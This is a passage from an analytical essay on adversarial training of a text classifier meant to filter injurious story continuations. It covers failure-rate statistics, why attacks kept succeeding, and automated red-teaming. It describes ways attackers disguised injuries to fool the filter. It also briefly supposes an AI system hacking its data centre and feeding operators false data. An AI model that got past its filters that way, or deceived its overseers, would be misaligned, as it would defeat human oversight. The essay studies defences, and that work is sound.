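and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from $R\,e^{-1.96s}$ to $R\,e^{1.96s}$. The hours do not appear in $s$. Longer tests give more precise results only because they produce more failures, so the better a classifier is, the longer the test has to be.

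In the injury experiment, people without the rewriting tool needed an average of 20 minutes to find a failure in the baseline classifier and 44 minutes in the final one. The widths of the published intervals correspond to roughly 90 failures in 30 hours for the baseline and 25 in 18 hours for the final classifier. With those counts, $R$ is 2.2 and $s$ is 0.23, which gives an interval of 1.4 to 3.4, close to the published 1.5 to 3.5.

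This calculation assumes that each failure is an independent discovery, but an attacker who finds a trick that works will use it again. If each trick had produced five of the counted texts, the 90 and 25 failures would be 18 and 5 discoveries, and the interval would widen to between 0.8 and 5.9, which is compatible with no improvement. In the tests with the tool, attackers submitted 1,584 texts against the four classifiers, and raters confirmed 84% of them, or about 1,330. The doubling in those tests would still be statistically significant if the confirmed texts came from only a fifth as many discoveries.

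### Other reasons the time can change

Differences in skill between attackers can easily be as large as the effect of training. The injury experiment controlled for this within the study by randomly assigning attackers to a classifier each day. Over 14 days, every attacker spent at least three days on each classifier. This also spread the effects of practice evenly. Ziegler and colleagues kept attackers on one classifier for a whole day to give them time to learn its particular weaknesses. They also divided the working time equally between classifiers, instead of collecting the same number of failures for each, because some attackers might have been better against one classifier than another.

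Random assignment could not stop attackers from learning a trick on the baseline and then using it against the final classifier. It also doesn't make the result valid for other attackers, because the 26 minutes per failure (with the tool) depends on who was attacking as well as on the classifier. In a study that runs over several rounds, the attackers also improve while the classifier does. The best control is to have some of them keep attacking an unchanged model, as Wallace and colleagues did.

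Pay affects what attackers look for. Someone who earns a bonus for each success has good reason to repeat whatever works and to submit the mildest texts that raters will confirm as failures. Ziegler and colleagues hired their attackers through another company and did not know the attackers' hourly pay, so another team would struggle to recreate the same incentives.

A stricter threshold also makes attacks take longer, even if the classifier hasn't learned anything. Using the same threshold for two classifiers doesn't make the comparison fair, because a score of 0.2% may not mean the same thing for both. A fairer comparison sets each threshold so that the filters interfere equally with ordinary use, as the injury researchers did.

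Testing with the same kind of attack as in training can also exaggerate progress. In Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising signs that a text had been made with the team's attack methods. If so, the time per failure rose for attackers who used those methods but may not have risen for others. The tests without the rewriting tool don't settle this, because the training data also included handwritten attacks. A better test would use an attack method that was not used in training.

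Researchers also have to decide what counts as fooling the model, and automatic scoring can distort the count. The platform that Romero Diaz and colleagues used accepted a model's answer as correct if it shared enough words with the right one. When one question asked what a film producer was working on, the model named a film instead of its sequel, and the platform still scored the answer as correct. The platform counted 47 of 100 questions as having fooled the model, while the attackers counted 55. The attackers then began to exploit the model's habit of giving short answers by asking for the "full location" of a story.

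*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes filters that protect a language model against misuse, uses a more elaborate procedure. A language model lists the key points that several complete answers to a forbidden question have in common, and a grader counts how many of these appear in the attacked system's answer. An attack counts as successful only if the answer covers a set share of the points, so the developer can change the number of failures by changing that share.

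Finally, two successful attacks may be the same attack in different words. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) offers a way to discount such repeats. It breaks each attack down into its building blocks, ignores any that all the attacks share, and measures the similarity of two attacks as the number of blocks they have in common divided by the number of different blocks in the two together. If one attack combines role play, a euphemism and a misspelling, and another combines role play, a euphemism and a foreign language, they share two blocks out of four, a similarity of 0.5. For $n$ equally weighted attacks with the same similarity $\rho$ between every pair, the paper's formula for the effective number of attacks becomes

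$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Ten attacks with no blocks in common count as ten, while ten attacks in which every pair shares half its blocks count as fewer than two. This may undercount discoveries, since a half-new attack can still reveal a new weakness, and the result depends on how finely the attacks are divided into blocks. But a plain count assumes that every text is a new discovery.

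### When labels are wrong more often than the filter

Suppose a share $m$ of the texts that a filter accepts are really injurious. Raters wrongly label a share $a$ of harmless texts as injurious and overlook a share $b$ of the injuries. The failure rate they measure is then

$$m(1-b) + (1-m)a$$

which is close to $m + a$ when $m$ and $b$ are small. Even a perfect filter, with $m$ at zero, would appear to fail at the rate $a$. If the filter's true failure rate is 0.003% and raters mislabel one harmless text in 10,000, the measured rate is 0.013%, and more than three quarters of the apparent failures are labelling errors. Halving the true rate would lower the measured rate by only about 12%. Detecting that change would take about 8.5 million outputs per classifier instead of 1.6 million. If nobody knows $a$ precisely, no number of outputs is enough to pin down a true rate well below it.

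Raters in the injury experiment had to match the researchers' labels on ten test snippets before they could start, and they did not know where a snippet came from. The first two raters still disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary snippets. If each rater errs independently at a rate $e$, they disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$, so $e$ was about 0.2%, or about 65 times the baseline system's failure rate. With a third rater to settle disagreements, the final label is wrong only when two of the three err, which happens at a rate of about $3e^2$, or 0.001%. That is still a third of the failure rate the researchers were trying to measure. The estimate is also optimistic because raters' errors are not independent, since an ambiguous sentence is likely to mislead several people in the same way.

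When there are only a few apparent failures, someone can reread them all. The injury researchers did this and found that neither of the final classifier's two misses was a clear injury. But by the rule of three, finding no clear misses among 2,447 injuries only shows that the rate of such misses is probably below 0.12%.

Rereading also cannot find injuries that the raters overlooked, which would be among the more than 70,000 snippets that both the classifier and the raters labeled harmless. A veiled injury is more likely than an obvious one to get past both, so the raters may have overlooked a much larger share of the classifier's misses than of injuries in general.

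Most submissions in attack tests really are failures, so labelling errors don't dominate the count, but they can bias comparisons between classifiers. Raters disagreed on 10.2% of adversarial snippets, which corresponds to an error rate of about 5% per rater. According to Ziegler and colleagues, attackers were especially likely to write borderline texts against the more robust classifiers, and raters had no "unsure" option, so they had to label each of these texts as an injury or not. The labels were therefore probably least reliable for the most robust classifier, which the researchers most wanted to assess.

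Ziegler told Filan that he wished the team had trained with a wide definition of failure, to leave a safety margin, and tested with a narrow one that covered only clear catastrophes. The team used the wide definition for both, so many of the failures it counted were cases that reasonable people could disagree about.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Ziegler and colleagues suggested that future work could measure very low failure rates with methods like adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks one very unlikely event into a series of fairly likely steps. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted this method to neural networks. The method requires a score for how close an input comes to making the network fail.

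1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and keep the tenth that come closest to a failure.
2. Copy these until there are 10,000 again, then alter each copy in many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it further from failure than the level reached so far.
3. Keep the closest tenth of the new set, and repeat until at least a tenth of the inputs are actual failures.
4. Multiply the shares from all the stages together. Nine stages of one in ten make one in a billion.

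The random steps also have to account for how common each input is in ordinary use, or the final figure would not be the probability of failure in ordinary use.

Webb and colleagues tested multilevel splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Of 500 properties that the network was supposed to have, other researchers had already proved that 172 could be violated. Plain sampling found no violations of the eight that are violated most rarely, even with 10 billion samples. Multilevel splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds per property, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

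The method is hard to apply to a text filter because a person must judge whether each altered sentence still describes an injury, whereas a program can check millions of altered car paths. The settings in the car test would mean 1,000 small steps for each of 10,000 texts at every stage, which would require tens of millions of judgements. The method also does not measure protection against attackers. Webb and colleagues point out that it can miss failures that are extremely rare under the chosen distribution of inputs, which are the ones a deliberate adversary would look for.

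Language models pose a further difficulty because text doesn't change smoothly. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, therefore took the small steps in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. They estimated the probability that small models would choose a particular next word, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Earlier methods that searched through actual texts often found no examples and so estimated the probability as zero.

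The paper's own method was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted for much more, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. For catastrophic failures, overestimating is usually safer than underestimating. The experiments avoided the labelling problem because a program can check which word a model chose.

Another approach makes failures more common and then corrects for it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from an altered version of a model that gives harmful answers more readily. It weights each answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the altered model's. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, where sampling from the original model would most likely find no failures. The injury researchers had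 no such weights for the violent passages in their first training set, so they needed a separate random sample for testing.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from the worst cases seen so far. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so every query has some probability $p$, often tiny, of producing a forbidden answer. The researchers measure $p$ for a sample of queries and convert it to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that among the most dangerous queries this score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

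Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has a $p$ of about one in 9 million, so $-\ln p$ is 16, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a $p$ of one in 3,000, so $-\ln p$ is 8. If $-\ln p$ keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the most dangerous of 10,000 will produce a failure about 2% of the time, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 14% of the time. A developer who had tried each of the 1,000 queries once would probably have seen no failure.

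In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the sample. The researchers note that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model, a case the study did not cover.

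A filter that always gives the same text the same score has no such probabilities. The nearest equivalent would be to measure how close the scores of injurious texts come to the threshold and extrapolate from the lowest scores. Texts from ordinary use would still be weak evidence about texts that people write to get a low score.

None of these methods estimates how many kinds of failure are still undiscovered. Biologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many species they have not yet seen. As *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains, the species seen only once are the best clue. If every sighting has been of a familiar species, there are probably few others, but if many species have turned up just once, there are likely to be many more. The statistician I. J. Good turned this into an estimate in 1953. If $f_1$ species have turned up exactly once in $n$ sightings, the chance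 that the next sighting is of a new species is about

$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

This is because any of the $n$ sightings could have come last, and the last sighting would have been of a new species only if that species appears nowhere else in the sample.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies this reasoning to machine learning systems, estimating how often a system in use will meet situations that are missing from its data or too rare there for it to handle reliably. A similar estimate could be made for attacks. If raters sorted 100 successful attacks by trick and found 20 tricks that had each appeared once, the next success would have about a 20% chance of using a new trick. A fall in this figure from round to round would be better evidence of progress than a longer time per failure, because repeated tricks would no longer inflate the count. But the estimate holds only while people keep attacking in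 the same way. When Dinan and colleagues let their attackers reply to a conversation instead of writing single messages, a family of new tricks appeared at once.

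## Why did failures remain after training?

The injury filter was trained on nearly 19,000 attack snippets and still accepted sentences in which somebody clearly died. dmz listed several choices that might explain this, including what the team asked attackers for, how rarely it updated the classifier and how it defined the task. If these choices were to blame, a more careful team could succeed with the same method. Alternatively, people may be able to disguise an injury in more ways than any affordable number of examples could teach. Several explanations could be true at once, and the experiment did not vary the suspected causes separately, so the evidence has to come from details of its data and from other studies.

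### Attackers wrote borderline cases

The attackers' task rewarded them for lowering the classifier's score, regardless of how severe the injury was. The easiest way to do that is to make the injury so faint that the classifier misses it and a human reader only just notices it. As a result, the training data contained many hints of injury and few explicit deaths, so the team was not surprised that the classifier still missed explicit deaths. dmz did not blame the attackers, who had done what the team asked.

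A classifier trained on hints of injury can still miss explicit injuries, probably because the two kinds of attack work differently. A borderline attack removes most of the evidence of an injury. The text about exploding eyes states the injury outright but places it between distracting passages about a peaceful garden and military advice. Training on borderline attacks can make a classifier better at noticing faint evidence without making it better at ignoring distractions.

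Explicit failures remained after training. In a small blind comparison of severity, the worst of ten attacks on the final classifier described a dead woman meeting her smiling father in the afterlife, which implies that he had died too. Researchers using the same tool found much worse failures, which Ziegler and colleagues attribute partly to different ways of searching.

Experiments with automated attacks also suggest that training on weak attacks protects poorly against strong ones. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) used software to attack classifiers for spam, film reviews and other texts by adding a short string of tokens to each text. Training small models on randomly chosen strings reduced the success rate of a much stronger attack only from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models improved less. Training on the strong attack protected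 models of every size against a weaker one. The parallel is loose because "strong" here means good at fooling the classifier, not severe in content.

If this explanation is right, failures remained mainly because of how the work was carried out. dmz suggested rewarding attackers for the most egregious failures and improving the tools for finding them. One researcher needed 40 minutes for the exploding-eyes example. At that rate, a thousand such examples would take about 670 hours of skilled work, which is expensive but possible. Each example would take more work as the classifier improved.

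### The classifier changed only once during the main attack

The researchers replaced the classifier once while collecting attacks with the rewriting tool. While the classifier stayed the same, an attacker who had found a trick had good reason to reuse it, because every text built on it counted equally. Surge AI described this as normal practice, saying that once its attackers had found a line of attack that worked, they could "double down" on it and explore variations. Ziegler told Filan that the attackers had relied on a handful of strategies and that there were almost certainly more.

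The classifier learns little from the hundredth example of the same trick. dmz thought the team should have collected many small batches and retrained on each, so that the classifier quickly learned the current tricks and attackers had to find new ones. This seems feasible, because training the classifier took 12 hours on a single graphics processor. Attackers could have faced a new version every day if raters had kept up with the labelling.

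Howe and colleagues added 200 new attacks per round, so the 4,904 tool-assisted training snippets would have been enough for about 25 such rounds. Attack success on several of their tasks fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. The twenty-round study by Wallace and colleagues likewise found that attacks on a regularly updated model made better training data than attacks on a fixed one. Updating the injury filter so rarely was therefore probably a mistake. But the software Howe and colleagues used attacked with the same method in every round, whereas people can change theirs, so more frequent updates might not have brought attack success against the injury filter anywhere near 5%.

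### The classifier may have learned a style

The paper's appendix describes one attack on the classifier trained only on handwritten attacks. In the original text, a man looking for survivors says he had expected to search through more than a hundred bodies.

| Time | Latest edit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3:27 | None | 67% |
| 3:35 | Mostly suggested words, at the start | 27% |
| 3:42 | Suggested words throughout | 6.6% |
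| 3:42 | A new clause written by hand | 11% |
| 3:46 | Suggested words at the end | 0.59% |
| 3:46 | Ending rewritten by hand | 7.2% |
| 3:48 | Suggested words at the end | 0.34% |
| 3:49 | Small correction by hand | 0.26% |
| 3:50 | Hand edits and suggested words | 0.2% |

The tool's suggestions lowered the score each time, while the two larger passages the attacker wrote by hand raised it. By the end, the speaker is "tearing around like a hundred mummified rotting bodies" and hopes to "perchance encounter That Lone Wanderer". Hardly anyone writes like this, and a classifier could learn to recognise it.

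Recognising the style of the tool-assisted snippets would help a classifier in training, because 62% of them were injurious, compared with 10% of the initial training set. A classifier that had learned only this would give higher scores to all texts in that style, including harmless ones. Attackers using the tool would then need longer to fool it, because they would have to remove the signs of the tool as well as disguise the injury. But an injury described in normal prose would get the same score as before. Learning the style may account for much of the measured gain, as dmz suspected.

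If the final classifier had learned only the style of the rewrites, it would have rejected harmless ones about as often as injurious ones. Comparing the two rates would test this directly, but Ziegler and colleagues published validation results only for the injurious rewrites, so the suspicion is still untested.

Other classifiers do learn such shortcuts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to detect malicious instructions to language models, using about 105,000 texts from 18 datasets. When the test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts, one of these classifiers ranked a malicious text below a harmless one in only 0.4% of pairs. When the test texts came from a dataset it had never seen, it did so in 8.8% of pairs. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features that Fomin examined depended on particular datasets being in the training data. Some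 datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, which made the source an easy clue to the label, but performance also dropped on unseen datasets that contained both kinds of text, as the injury data did.

Safety filters released by companies show a similar drop on unfamiliar material. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them. The most accurate overall, from Alibaba, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. It may have been trained on the public prompts or similar texts. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many presented harmful requests as business or research. One of IBM's filters fell by only 6.5 percentage points, so a large drop is not inevitable.

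More rounds of attacks and training could in principle remove the shortcut. Once the classifier treats the tool's style as a sign of an injury, only attacks without that style get through. Training on these attacks makes the style a less useful clue, and with each round the attacks share less apart from the injuries. Eventually, attacks would look just like ordinary text, and a classifier that caught them would also have to catch injuries described in ordinary text.

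This depends on attackers being able to write such texts. dmz expected the same difficulty with far more powerful systems: if the attacks are too weak to fool a model, it may learn to resist them without becoming reliable in general. Stopping after a few rounds was a mistake in how the method was carried out, but any method of producing attacks is likely to leave some trace that a classifier can learn.

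### The classifier never fitted the attacks

The classifier learned little from the attacks: it gave more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted rewrites less than a 50% chance of being injurious. If it had learned only to recognise the tool's style, its best score for every rewrite would have been at least 62%, the share that raters had labelled injurious. (The post gives this share as 79%, perhaps because it includes texts labelled "unsure", which counted as injurious in training.) The classifier had therefore not fully learned even this shortcut, and at most had learned to score texts in that style slightly higher.

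The finished filter rejected nearly all of the injurious rewrites because its threshold was only 0.18%, so even a low injury score led to rejection. Training may not fully explain this result. Attackers had only needed to get these texts to score below 5%, so some may already have scored above 0.18% before training.

Such low scores leave the attacker little work to do. In the attack traced above, one batch of suggested words cut the score from 7.2% to 0.34%, a factor of about 21. A score of 2% has to fall by a factor of only about 11 to get below a threshold of 0.18%. If training had raised the text's score to 90%, the attacker would have had to start almost from the beginning.

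According to dmz, the models were too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. Training for only a single pass through the data may have contributed, but repeating the human-written attacks had made almost no difference, so a lack of repetition was probably not the main problem. The published figure is for held-out rewrites, so it doesn't show whether the classifier failed to learn the training attacks at all or memorised them without learning anything that carried over to new ones.

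The remaining failures were partly a fault of execution, since a team can choose a larger model. The small number of examples is harder to fix because people have to write them. At 13 to 26 minutes per successful example, one person working full time can find at most a few dozen a day.

### Failing for lack of understanding

The injury classifier could fail by accident, because it misunderstood a sentence. If it didn't understand that a texted weather report was code for a wounding, it accepted the sentence, however well its training had taught it to reject injuries. dmz called this a failure of capability, and contrasted it with catastrophes that an AI system can cause only because it is competent, such as hacking into the data centre where it runs and feeding the operators false data so that everything seems fine.

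Ziegler told Filan that most failures of current AI systems happen because the systems are "too dumb". He expected these failures to become rarer as systems improve, whereas failures in which a capable system pursues the wrong goal would not go away and would become more frightening. The team cared mainly about the second kind. It also thought these should be easier to prevent in one respect, because a system able to carry out such a plan is also able not to.

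The team proposed two changes to make the injury task more like this. They would count only injuries that the completion vividly described, and they would train the story generator itself not to write them, instead of training a separate filter. A very weak generator would then almost never fail, because random words rarely describe an injury vividly. A generator that did fail would have to have learned how people describe injuries, and the team hoped that this would also enable it to learn to avoid them. Ziegler conceded to Filan that a narrower definition alone would not make the failures deliberate or coherent enough to resemble the ones he feared.

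This is a good reason to choose a different task for research on AI systems that might deliberately misbehave. It is less relevant to someone who needs to filter texts that other people write, because there the skill comes from the attacker, who exploits the filter's lack of understanding. dmz thought that much bigger models would have improved the project's results without teaching the team much about keeping AI systems from pursuing the wrong goals. Better results would be enough for someone who only wants a better filter.

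### Are there too many ways to fail?

If any of the explanations so far is right, a better-run version of the experiment could succeed. A more pessimistic explanation is that there are too many possible failures for any feasible number of examples to cover.

In the extreme case, failures have no pattern. Filan quotes the paper's example of a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that looks random. A model might misbehave whenever the hash of its input begins with 80 zeros. No text is "nearly" such a trigger, so attackers cannot work towards one by watching the score, and finding one does not help them find another.

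If a classifier failed only on texts whose hash begins with 30 zero bits, it would fail on about one text in a billion. A hundred attackers who each tried 10,000 texts would have about a 0.1% chance of finding at least one failure. A system that handled ten billion texts would fail on about nine. The injury classifier's failures were easier to find because attackers could usually lower the score step by step, but the example shows that a failed search is not in itself evidence of safety.

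Ordinary disguises do have patterns, but how much training on them helps depends on how much a classifier learns from each example. Suppose an attacker can combine any of 20 kinds of harm with any of 20 ways of describing it, 20 distractions and 20 settings, for a total of 160,000 disguises. The roughly 6,400 successful attacks in the injury classifier's training data could cover at most 4% of them. A classifier that learned the elements separately would need examples of only 80 elements, while one that learned whole combinations would need examples of nearly all 160,000. A large space of failures therefore prevents adversarial training from working only if the model generalises poorly.

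The best evidence that even very capable models can generalise poorly comes from the board game Go. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested the loop of finding failures and training on them under unusually good conditions. The program being defended, KataGo, plays far better than any human. The rules limit the attacker to a small set of legal moves, and the result of each game automatically provides a correct label. Earlier researchers had discovered that KataGo could lose to a weak opponent that tricked it into forming a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, an attack that amateurs easily learn to defend against.

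Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training an attacking program against KataGo and then training KataGo against the attacker. The final version of KataGo beat all the attackers it had trained against, losing only a few percent of games. But a new attacker, trained with 26% as much computing power as that version, won 90% of games against it. Another attacker, which had never played against the intermediate versions, won 81% of games after training with less than 5% as much computing power. KataGo still plays at a superhuman level at the search setting used in those games.

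Nearly all of the attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring trick. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, in ways that make little difference to a human player. Nine rounds of training had taught the program to handle the rings it had seen, but not rings in general. KataGo's developer had separately trained a version on ring positions, and a new attacker beat it in 91% of games with an unrelated trick, getting it to give away two stones for no reason.

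Shirali and colleagues had shown mathematically that progress can stall over repeated rounds, and the Go results show something similar in a real program. They also give reason to doubt that failures of understanding disappear as systems become more capable, because KataGo was superhuman and still misjudged a shape that an amateur can learn to recognise.

The rounds did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games did much worse when KataGo searched more deeply, and at deep search the final version was harder to beat than the original. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) had found a similar effect after KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training. The original attacker stopped winning, and a retrained one won 47% of games but needed more computing power per point of win rate than before the defence. According to the paper, much more adversarial training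 could plausibly make attacks require too much computing power to carry out. That would protect against attackers with limited computing power but would not remove the failures.

### Do larger models learn more from each attack?

The main reply to the pessimistic view is that larger models need fewer examples. Responding to comments on the first announcement, dmz said he was not very disturbed that attackers were still winning, because he expected much bigger models to learn dramatically more from each example. In the paper, Ziegler and colleagues were more cautious. They thought a larger model would do substantially better than their 304-million-parameter classifier, but that the situation would otherwise stay much the same, because even the best models failed to understand many things that people understand.

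Howe and colleagues tested the effect of model size most directly, comparing classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Without adversarial training, larger classifiers were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack they used fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time, but on spam, a 6.7-billion-parameter model was easier to fool than one about fifty times smaller.

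With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacks, to become equally hard to fool. They needed more computing power, because each training step takes more computation in a larger model. This is usually worthwhile when people write the attacks, because each example takes someone many minutes. But large and small models benefited in proportion, so a large model that started with an advantage kept it without extending it. This was less than the dramatic improvement dmz had expected.

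Larger models also generalised further, up to a point. In training, the attack string always came at the end of the text. When the researchers inserted it nine tenths of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When they put it at the beginning, no model of any size was reliably protected. That last result is less certain because the test used only one training run per model. Still, moving a string to the front of a text is a small change compared with what a human attacker can do.

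The study also compared the costs of attack and defence. For a given model, the computing power $A$ that an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time grew with the computing power $D$ spent on adversarial training roughly as

$$A = c\,D^{s}$$

with $s$ below 1 at every size the researchers tested. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a developer who spent a hundred times as much would raise the attacker's cost only tenfold. But the curves shifted in the defender's favour as models grew. Howe and colleagues concluded that if this continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually cost more than defending it. That is an extrapolation, and it concerns attacks by software on fairly simple tasks.

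In two studies, larger models were not consistently harder to attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three models that score the quality of answers, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Inserted sentences fooled the larger models more often, though the middle one was generally the hardest to fool. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared three sizes of an Alibaba language model and also found no consistent benefit from size, while attackers reliably did better when they used more computing power. Neither study tested whether larger models gain more from adversarial training, so they do not contradict the result of Howe and colleagues. But they do suggest that developers should not expect a classifier to resist attacks just because it is larger.

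The exchange over GPT-3 under the dmz post raises the same issue on a very small scale, because the model's size alone was not enough even for one text. GPT-3 recognised the exploding eyes only when told to go through the text step by step, and the result depended on how that instruction was worded. When Quintin Pope used the more common instruction to "think step by step", its reasoning was often confused, and in one attempt it concluded that the text contained no violence.

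Pope also pointed out that a classifier of this kind answers only yes or no, so it has no score on which to set a strict threshold. He suggested asking about each text many times and rejecting it if enough of the answers reported violence. The developer would need more than 500 answers per text to be as strict as the injury filter, which rejected anything with more than a 0.18% estimated chance of injury. Another commenter, Sam Marks, proposed training an ordinary classifier to read the text together with GPT-3's reasoning. That would restore the score, but attackers could again try to lower it.

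### Why the team moved to simpler tasks

The team next turned to tasks in which a program could recognise a catastrophe, so they could run experiments without waiting for attackers and raters. The model still had to avoid a specific behaviour on every possible input.

Several of the questions dmz listed for this work correspond to the suspected mistakes. The team wanted to know whether a model has to train on the worst failures or can learn to resist them from weaker attacks, how often the model needs updating, and whether a few batches of more varied examples could replace many small ones. Other questions concerned ways to search for failures, and relaxed adversarial training, in which the attacker does not have to produce an actual input that makes the model fail.

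The post acknowledged that many of the answers would not transfer perfectly to the AI systems in use or to much more powerful ones. Tasks with an automatic checker also leave no doubt about labels, such as whether somebody "had lost it" or had merely looked unwell, so they cannot show how much borderline texts and uncertain labels contributed to the injury classifier's failures.

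## Can software or language models replace the human attacker?

Software can write attacks far faster than people can, and since 2025 several groups have trained guard models against attacking programs that adapt as the guards do. These guards catch more attacks than guards trained on fixed data. But an attacking program's texts must be checked to see whether they are really forbidden, and only people can do this reliably for content such as injuries described indirectly. People also still find many of the new kinds of failure, which models then use to generate more examples.

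### What one failure costs

When Redwood Research announced the injury classifier in May 2022, it compared two ways to find a failure in the baseline version. Raters would have had to label about 30,000 random outputs to find one, which would have cost about $10,000. An attacker using the rewriting tool found one in 13 minutes, for about $8.

A reader objected that this wasn't a like-for-like comparison, because attackers without the tool would also find failures far more often than random sampling does. The team agreed, and later found that unaided attackers needed 20 minutes per failure, or about $12 at the same hourly rate. Nearly all of the saving therefore came from having a person look for failures, and the tool saved only another $4 per failure. At the same rate, finding a failure in the final classifier costs about $16 with the tool and $27 without it.

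The two methods also find different things, since most of the $8 failures were borderline texts that the story generator might never have written.

Each failure costs only a few dollars to find by hand, but a training set needs many. At 13 minutes each, finding 5,000 failures would take people nearly 1,100 hours and cost about $40,000, and both figures would double if they were attacking the final classifier. Software is attractive mainly because it could produce that many in a day and do so again after every retraining.

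### Who decides whether an attack worked?

Ziegler and colleagues note that most research on automatic attacks against language models avoids the labelling problem, because either a program can check the answer or the changes to the text are too small to affect the answer. In the injury task, a program could not check the answer, and changes to the text could affect it.

One way around this is to have software reword a text that people have already labelled as injurious, and assume that the label still applies. Another reader of the announcement suggested this, guessing that the reworded text would quite often still describe an injury. Even if that is true of rewordings in general, it could be false of the ones that seem to fool the classifier. Suppose software rewords 1,000 injurious texts and 950 of them still describe an injury. The classifier wrongly accepts 10 of the 950, and correctly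 accepts 40 of the 50 that have become harmless. All 50 accepted texts would look like failures, but 40 of them are harmless. A developer who trained on all 50 as injuries would mostly be teaching the classifier to reject harmless texts.

The problem gets worse as the classifier improves, because real failures become rarer while the harmless texts remain. It also fits the result of the injury experiment, where raters found an injury in only 21% of the GPT-3 paraphrases that got past the classifier.

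Researchers can also let a model or another program do the judging. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used a language model to judge attacks of familiar kinds and ready-made detectors for unfamiliar ones, but acknowledges that human judges would have been preferable. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes a tournament between attacking and defending systems in which an automatic analysis tool flagged most of the attacks counted as successful, and human judges flagged only a small fraction. Against one of the five defenders, the human judges awarded the attacker no points. An attacker's score clearly depended on whether the tool or the human judges assigned it, though the two may have been checking for different faults.

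Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, trained one language model to write questions that would make another misbehave. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce whatever earns a reward, and a classifier supplied the reward. This can work when the classifier is judging some other model's output. But in the injury experiment the classifier was itself the target, so if it had also supplied the reward, it would have scored any injury that fooled it as harmless and given no reward.

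### Two classifiers that disagree

Ziegler and colleagues tried to get around this with two injury classifiers trained on somewhat different data. If the two give very different answers about the same text, at least one must be wrong, and the method doesn't require knowing which. The researchers therefore rewarded a language model for writing texts on which the classifiers disagreed.

The model did find disagreements, but they often came from one classifier rejecting a harmless text rather than the other missing an injury. On ordinary stories, the baseline classifier at its strict threshold rejected about 25,000 harmless test snippets and missed two injuries. So the easiest way to make two such classifiers disagree is probably to write something harmless that only one of them mistakes for an injury.

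The texts were also repetitive, a common problem in reinforcement learning known as mode collapse. Once a model finds one kind of text that earns the reward, it can keep getting the reward by writing small variations of that text. The team dropped the approach without measuring it rigorously, but thought later attempts might do better.

Even a more varied attacker of this kind would have received no reward for finding an injury that both classifiers missed, because the classifiers would have agreed. Classifiers trained on similar data seem to share many failures, since most of the final injury classifier's weaknesses had been there from the start.

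### Does an attacker have to know more than its target?

The team also had a theoretical reason to expect little from a machine attacker. Suppose the attacker and the classifier both start from the same pretrained language model, so they begin with roughly the same information. If the attacker can learn to write a set of injurious texts reliably, it must have learned something about what makes them injurious. The classifier could have learned the same thing from equivalent training data, so a properly trained classifier would recognise all of those texts.

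Ziegler and colleagues argue that if a language model could judge text more accurately than the best available classifier, there would be some way to extract that ability, and the result would be the new best classifier.

The announcement said that this had made the idea too unpromising to try, but the paper describes an attempt with two classifiers. The team later added a note that the matter was more subtle than they had thought and that they no longer completely stood by their claims. The argument can fail in at least four places.

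The first is search. The argument concerns texts that the attacker can write *reliably*, but an attacker that succeeds once in a thousand tries can still be useful, as long as it has access to the classifier's score and something else can confirm the label. In the Go experiments by Tseng and colleagues, attackers beat KataGo after training with a fraction of its computing power. They didn't need to be better at Go overall, because they could play many games against KataGo and the rules determined who won. Training the classifier on the texts a search finds also supplies the "equivalent training data" that the argument assumes. An attacker may therefore help during training even if the argument is right about the final result.

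Extra computation can also help. GPT-3 recognised the exploding eyes as an injury only when it went through the text step by step. A slow judge of that kind could label texts for a fast classifier that processes each text in one pass. As the argument implies, the slow judge would itself be a better classifier, but it might be too expensive for a developer to run on every output.

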